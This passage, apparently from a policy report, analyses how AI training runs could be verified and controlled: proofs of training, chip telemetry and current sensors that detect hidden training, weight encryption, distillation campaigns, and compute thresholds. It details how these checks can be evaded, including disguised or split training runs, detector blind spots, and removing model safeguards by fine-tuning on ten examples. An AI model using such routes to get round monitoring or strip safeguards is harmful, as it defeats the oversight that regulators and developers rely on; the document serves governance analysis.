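Checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Suppose someone multiplies a table of numbers with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by another with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a result with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random column, such as (1, 2). Multiplying the second table by this column gives (17, 23), and multiplying the first table by that gives (63, 143). The reported result multiplied by the original column also gives (63, 143), so it passes. If the 22 had been a 23, the first number would have been 65 and the result would have failed. For large tables, this check takes far less work than the full multiplication.

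*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate version of this idea. It turns the tables into polynomials and reduces the check to a single random point. For operations that aren't simple arithmetic, the trainer proves that each value appears in a published table of correct answers.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long and often random, and because each step depends on the one before. The largest network for which anyone has proved updates to all the weights appears to have about 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove each update of such a network. Gensyn's run had roughly 85,000 steps, so proving them at that speed would take about 2.4 years, and Gensyn's model is 160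 times larger. *zkDL* (2023) reported less than a second per update for a network of similar size but a different design, so proving time evidently depends on much more than the number of weights.

Fine-tuning an adapter is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. Liao and colleagues say their system covers every step of adapter training for models with up to 13 billion weights. That is the largest model in these results with a claimed proof of training, although adapter training changes only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step of 2,048 tokens takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter. If the seed company trained an adapter on its 100 million tokens, proving the run at those speeds would take 9 to 18 days, compared with 33 minutes for the job itself. Those times are probably too low for a 70-billion-weight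 model, since the smaller adapter already needed 24 gigabytes of memory.

To avoid the computation needed to prove a training run, Liang and colleagues instead prove how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model, by adding up measurements of its main operations. This could confirm that a checkpoint passed an agreed test before the next stage of training. But the proof doesn't cover the data or procedure that produced the checkpoint, so it can't show that the run matched its manifest.

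A proof of training cannot show what other chips were doing at the time, so a company could produce a valid proof for the approved run while carrying out a forbidden one on those chips.

### Recognising training from outside

Monitoring every chip's activity could reveal that second run, because training and inference differ in their power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds not included in its examples, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary non-training jobs. The readings come from the chip itself, so an operator who controls the machine could falsify them unless new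 hardware prevents it.

A sensor outside the chip doesn't have this weakness. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a current sensor around a cable supplying an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. His detector learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it is an allowlist, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's program is closer to a blocklist.

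The detector examines the current in five-second windows and raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways that were new to it. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference, and the detector found all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It would have caught the seed company's 33-minute job almost as soon as it began.

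The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip ran inference for only about half an hour of that time and was otherwise idle. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but half an hour is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. A correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

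The detector depends on a reference recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice at once. When the recording contained training, the detector treated training as normal. It missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work, so it appeared to be working well. Verifiers can test the detector by running known training, but a faulty detector can pass, because in some cases it still flagged ordinary training while missing hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. With a short recording from one day, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the inference on other days.

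These results are impressive, but they cover only one chip and a small model with 168 million weights. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector, or a data centre that serves many models to customers at once. Each kind of declared work would need its own recording, and nobody knows how quickly that work would grow. Using a detector trained elsewhere also has problems. One published classifier, which other researchers built from their own recordings, mistook all of Kimpson's prompt processing for training.

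Nvidia has already tried restricting one kind of work on chips it sold to the public. In February 2021 it announced that the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed. The company said a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and its driver software would stop people from removing the limit. In March it accidentally published a test version of the driver without the limit. Nvidia extended the restriction to other cards that year, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the restricted cards.

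Nvidia's limiter had to recognise only one publicly documented calculation, which is much easier than recognising forbidden training. It still failed, partly because Nvidia made a mistake and partly because owners had physical access to the cards, controlled the software and had a financial reason to keep trying to bypass the limiter. An external sensor is harder to defeat with software alone, but it can only raise an alarm.

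### What the checker learns

Closer checking generally exposes more of the developer's secrets. Under Shavit's approach, an auditor gets the code, data and weights for the sampled parts of a run, which may include the techniques that give a company its lead. Petrie and colleagues argue that such transparency between rival states could endanger national security and speed up the AI race by spreading the technology. An inspector trusted by both sides could avoid this by reporting only whether a run complied, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would agree on one.

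| Method | What the checker receives | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | Signed totals | Little, if the report gives only a limit |
| Sampled replay | Checkpoints, code and data for each sample | Weights and training methods |
| Proof of training | Commitments and a proof | Nothing beyond the proved claim |
| Current sensor | A recording and a list of declared work | Possibly the model's design |

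Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered the architecture of models from a GPU's magnetic signals, which explains the sensor's place in the table even though it never touches the data. A cautious operator would want the recording to stay inside a sealed device that sends out only alarms.

Guarantee processors could do something similar for receipts. They would add up the detailed records privately and sign a statement such as "this model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP", without giving the exact figure. The developer would reveal very little, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware instead of an inspector. This method depends on future chips, while sampled replay works on existing ones.

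Petrie and Aarne suggest several compromises. The operator could keep sealed logs that nobody opens unless there is an incident, or regulators could receive the logs after a delay, when the techniques are no longer new. A language model running on the developer's premises could also check the records and output only a verdict. Sealed and delayed logs protect secrets but delay detection.

False alarms are also a problem, because the simplest way for an innocent developer to clear itself is to reveal its work. Petrie and Aarne propose that the developer could instead build a small, harmless job that triggers the same alarm, to show that the detector makes that kind of mistake. They also consider keeping the detection rules secret so that cheats can't practise against them. Secrecy would be hard to maintain against a state, though, and some agreements would need open rules. A verifier could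 instead update the rules from time to time and apply the new rules to old logs, which might catch cheats who had escaped detection earlier.

Private reports also cover only what someone chose beforehand to check. A certificate that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't show whether the operator changed the objective halfway through. An auditor who replayed that part of the run might notice the change, but would have to see the objective to do so.

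## What remains of a permission when the model can be copied or the run redefined

A permission covers particular files or a single run. Someone without permission could copy the files, alter them, train another model to imitate the original model, split the run into parts, or wait until the same result takes less computing. The table shows which controls still work in each case.

| Change | Effect on the permission | What still binds | Why, and where it stops |
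|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | The digest still matches, but the copy may be on a machine that never checks it | Encryption, if the thief took only the encrypted file; chip licences | The copy needs a key and a chip to run. Readable weights on unlicensed chips need no permission |
| Modified copy | The digest changes, so a blocklist misses the file | An allowlist on the machine that loads it | An allowlist refuses every unlisted file, but only on machines that have one |
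| Functional copy | The new model shares no file with the original | Limits on access to the original; a permission for the new model's training run | Imitation takes many answers and some computing. The answers can look like ordinary use |
| Run divided among sites or stages | Each part may fall below a threshold | Chip licences; a compute total that travels with each checkpoint | Every chip needs a licence wherever it is. Totals fail if one site keeps no record |
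| Same capability with less compute | The whole run falls below the threshold | An allowlist for runs of every size; tests of the finished model | Neither depends on a FLOP count, but both create far more work for reviewers |

### A stolen warhead and a stolen file

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta had chosen who received the weights but had no technical control over what those people did with them.

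A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The thief can then make more copies, paying only for storage. A stolen nuclear warhead, by contrast, is a single object whose owner can discover the loss by counting the stockpile, and a permissive action link can still prevent the thief from detonating it.

Encrypted weights are the closest equivalent to a locked warhead. Unlike some warheads, an encrypted file can't disable itself after too many wrong codes, because an attacker can keep a spare copy and go on guessing. The key therefore has to be too long to guess at any speed. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all.

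Weights and warheads differ more once a lock fails. A thief who unlocks one warhead has one working weapon, because the others have different codes. But if he decrypts one copy of the weights, he and anyone he sends it to can run the model on any suitable computer. Key release therefore works only if every approved machine protects the weights.

An exact copy of a model file has the same digest as the original, so a cooperating cloud provider or model-sharing site can recognise a leaked copy and refuse it. This stops working as soon as someone changes the file.

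### Altered weights

In January 2024 a language model with 70 billion weights appeared online under an unfamiliar name. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model from Mistral, a French AI developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked version was compressed, so its digest would not have matched the original's.

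Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards as well as change its digest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites as its main evidence a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

No compute threshold could catch a job that small. If each of the ten examples had 500 tokens, one pass through them with a 70-billion-weight model would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. One of the seed company's chips could do that in five seconds. Gomes points out that European guidelines have the same gap, because they place a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification is significant, and the most dangerous changes need almost no computing.

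Qi and colleagues' attack worked on both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama 2. OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Keeping the weights secret therefore did not prevent harmful modification, but OpenAI still held the modified model and could have tested the new checkpoint and refused to serve it. With Llama 2, only the owner of each computer could refuse to run a modified copy. Ansari likewise finds that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model, while controls on the hosting platform can survive.

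People also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. Both original models may be permitted, but the merged model has different weights and therefore a new digest, and nobody has tested it. An allowlist would refuse it until someone tested it.

An allowlist is safe but laborious. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users increasingly published modified versions of existing ones. At one hour per model, reviewing two million would occupy 1,000 people for a year. An allowlist is practical for a company that serves 20 configurations, but much less practical for everyone who shares models online.

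### Copies made from a model's answers

Others can copy a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, one model learns from the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

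| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Those totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach. A limit on each account would therefore have to be very strict to make much difference. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

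In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). OpenAI reported a smaller campaign that began in July (OpenAI, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*). Its operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before answering, which OpenAI withholds from users. They sent about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, roughly four each (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). OpenAI did not say how many succeeded.

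The accusers made these findings themselves and have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the July campaign, while Moonshot denied in the same month that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission. The volume of suspicious traffic is fairly good evidence that someone was collecting answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much those answers improved any particular model.

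Digests and key release don't help against distillation, because the teacher's weights stay on the developer's servers. Safeguards that block dangerous answers help only partly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that are also useful for cyberattacks, and the student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards.

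Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry group, says the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs it learns from and how much compute is available to train it. Both could be points of control. Developers have concentrated on the first:

- Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.
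- OpenAI ran an internal test of attempts to recover protected reasoning. On average, 54.0% succeeded against GPT-6 Astra as first protected, but only 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards.

Both improvements are large, but nobody outside the companies has confirmed them. Clubic reports in *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* that Anthropic's evidence comes from internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The figures also cover the model's reasoning, not its final answers. A company can hide the reasoning, but it has to give customers the answers they pay for, and a student model can learn from those too.

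The defences also burden honest customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false-positive rate as less than 0.1%. At just under that rate, a service with ten million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block almost 10,000 of them. Clubic reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, to make repeated attempts more expensive.

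Controlling the student's training run is harder. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts copying. That is probably true of building a strong student from scratch, but the student could start from a model that anyone can download, and training it on the collected answers may take little computing. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, training a 70-billion-weight model on them once would take about 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the seed company's 64 chips could do in three days.

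An admission check could require a permission for those three days of training, but digests of the training data wouldn't show which model had written the text. A signature would identify the data's supplier, who might lie about where the text came from. The reviewer would have to recognise the teacher's style or ask the teacher's developer to search its records. American developers have started to share some of this information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies exchange evidence of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

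A student model can also be released for anyone to copy. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable model with published weights to date. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. If Anthropic is right, anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 can use capabilities extracted from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without either company's permission.

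### Runs split into smaller runs

A rule that applies only above a compute threshold gives developers a reason to split up large training runs. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In principle, someone could have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. If different cloud providers had hosted the jobs and not shared their records, none would have seen a large training run.

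Successive training stages can be traced because each has to start from the checkpoint the last one produced. If every provider recorded the digests of the first and last checkpoints, an auditor could match the end of one job with the start of the next, unless someone had altered the file in between. Signed compute totals, like those that guarantee processors could attach to weights, would work better, because the second provider could start counting where the first stopped. But a checkpoint from an unmonitored site would have no total. The provider could treat it as having used the maximum allowed, but this would also block people who had innocently downloaded an old model.

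An allowlist is less vulnerable to run-splitting than a threshold. If even a job of 10²² FLOP needs its own permission, a developer who divides a run into 58 parts has to apply 58 times, though the reviewers still have to notice that the applications belong together.

Developers can also spread a run across several sites at once. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods let each site train alone for a while before combining its results with the others'. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, combined results only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per weight, a full set of corrections is 20 GB. Sending it in 38 minutes takes about 70 megabits a second, which many home internet connections provide.

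This undermines the proposal to restrict the links between chips. A one-gigabit link would take about 19 minutes to carry the corrections for the seed company's model. That would severely slow an ordinary run, but not one that exchanged corrections every 38 minutes. Each site would still need enough chips to hold the whole model and its training state, so limiting the size of each connected group of chips might matter more than limiting the speed of the links between groups.

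The largest training run over ordinary internet connections so far appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to its March 2026 technical report. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 200 times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In April 2026 Ansari put the largest models trained this way at 10 billion weights, but that figure was already out of date.

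Decentralised training cannot yet hide a frontier run, and the research that Ansari reviews does not settle whether it can keep up with the frontier. But it does weaken controls that depend on finding one enormous data centre. A network of volunteers has no single operator whom a regulator could order to stop. Chip licences would still work, but only if the volunteers' chips had the lock built in, so that each chip needed a licence to run.

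### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less training compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log *g* years to fall tenfold.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to a roughly threefold fall each year. Across the confidence interval, a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

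*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, combined many benchmarks into a single scale and estimated algorithmic progress at roughly sixfold a year. That estimate depends on the scale and on figures for each model's training compute, which outsiders often have to guess. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. He included improvements made after the main training run and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. His figure may also include some distillation, since a later model can match an earlier one with little compute by learning from its answers.

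| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixteenfold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Suppose a law requires permission for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP because of a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At the slowest rate in the table, a developer could reach that capability without permission in a little over two years. At the fastest, it would take ten months, which is less time than many legislatures need to amend a law.

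A single compute threshold can't both single out frontier models and keep catching a fixed capability, because the first requires raising it and the second requires lowering it. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models roughly quadruples every year. A threshold that tracks the frontier therefore has to rise about fourfold a year, while one meant to catch a fixed capability has to fall at least threefold. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, the first would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years and the second would drop to 1.1 × 10²⁴ or lower. Ansari also cites a warning that simply lowering thresholds to catch small dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

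Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after training. A model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one attempt, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it makes many. A developer could also train a large teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student trained below the threshold.

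Testing the finished model avoids these problems because the result doesn't depend on how much compute was used to train it. But a developer who needed no permission for the training run may have no reason to submit the model for testing.

All these routes help explain why freely downloadable models stay close to the best closed ones. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Greater efficiency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls by only about 30% in four months. Developers of open models also have large clusters, read published research and, if the accusations are right, distil closed models.

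The four-month estimate is an average for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly. Still, it suggests how long a control on closed models alone can keep a capability from becoming widely available. If a company restricted a new configuration in January, people might be able to download a comparable model in May. Four months could be long enough to repair the software flaws that the restricted model had found, but it is far too short to develop a vaccine.

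### Whether scarce chips make up for copyable weights

Supporters of chip controls accept that weights are easy to copy. They argue that a copy still needs chips, which are physical, scarce and hard to make, so the controls should be on the chip. Sastry and colleagues made the general case for controlling AI through hardware, and Anthropic uses a version of this argument when it says that limiting access to chips limits both training and distillation.

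The argument is strongest for training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for about 290 days if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. Critics point out that running the finished model takes far less hardware. A server with eight chips can run many large models, and a compressed model with 70 billion weights fits on a personal computer.

Chip locks would therefore need much wider coverage to prevent people from running a model than to prevent them from training one. Suppose there were a million advanced chips and 99% of them needed a current licence. Someone who wanted to train a frontier model in secret would have to commit all of the other 10,000 to one project for most of a year. Someone with a stolen model could run a copy on just eight of them, or 1,250 copies at once on all 10,000.

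Supporters can reply that chip licences could deny a state the large data centres it would need to run millions of copies at once. This argument holds up well for harms that depend on volume, such as mass fraud, but poorly for harms that need only a few good outputs, such as breaking into one particular network. The hardware advantage is also shrinking. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

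Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, raises a different objection, that restricting access may itself reduce safety. Most countries can't train frontier models. A study he cites found that only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. If governments restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, he argues, users will turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and providers in countries with weaker rules. Officials would then know less about how people were using AI.

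Gomes says only that restriction "may" displace risk, and his evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But neither figure shows that the restrictions made anyone less safe overall. The smuggling case doesn't show how many chips the controls kept from other buyers, and an employee using a forbidden chatbot is very different from a government turning to an unregulated supplier.

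He would let weights circulate and, like the supporters, put the safeguards in the chips. His first rules would make chips log large training runs, tie each copy of a frontier model to an attested machine, and check in periodically. Tying copies to machines is hard to reconcile with published weights, because there is no key to withhold and a chip that recognised a model by its digest would miss an altered copy. He also suggests compute caps on unattested work to stop people from removing safeguards, but a job with ten training examples would fit under almost any cap.

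Older chips are a problem for Gomes's proposal and every other chip lock. He compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging gases, when governments set stricter standards for new products but tolerated old ones for years. He expects the share of computing without safeguards to fall similarly as new chips enter service.

That comparison leaves out efficiency. An old chip can do more with each improvement in training methods, whereas an old refrigerator doesn't do more damage each year. Petrie and Aarne estimated that locked chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after 3.7 years and 1.7 × 10²² after 7.9 years. A group with 64 unlocked chips would need about two years for the first run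 and eight days for the second.
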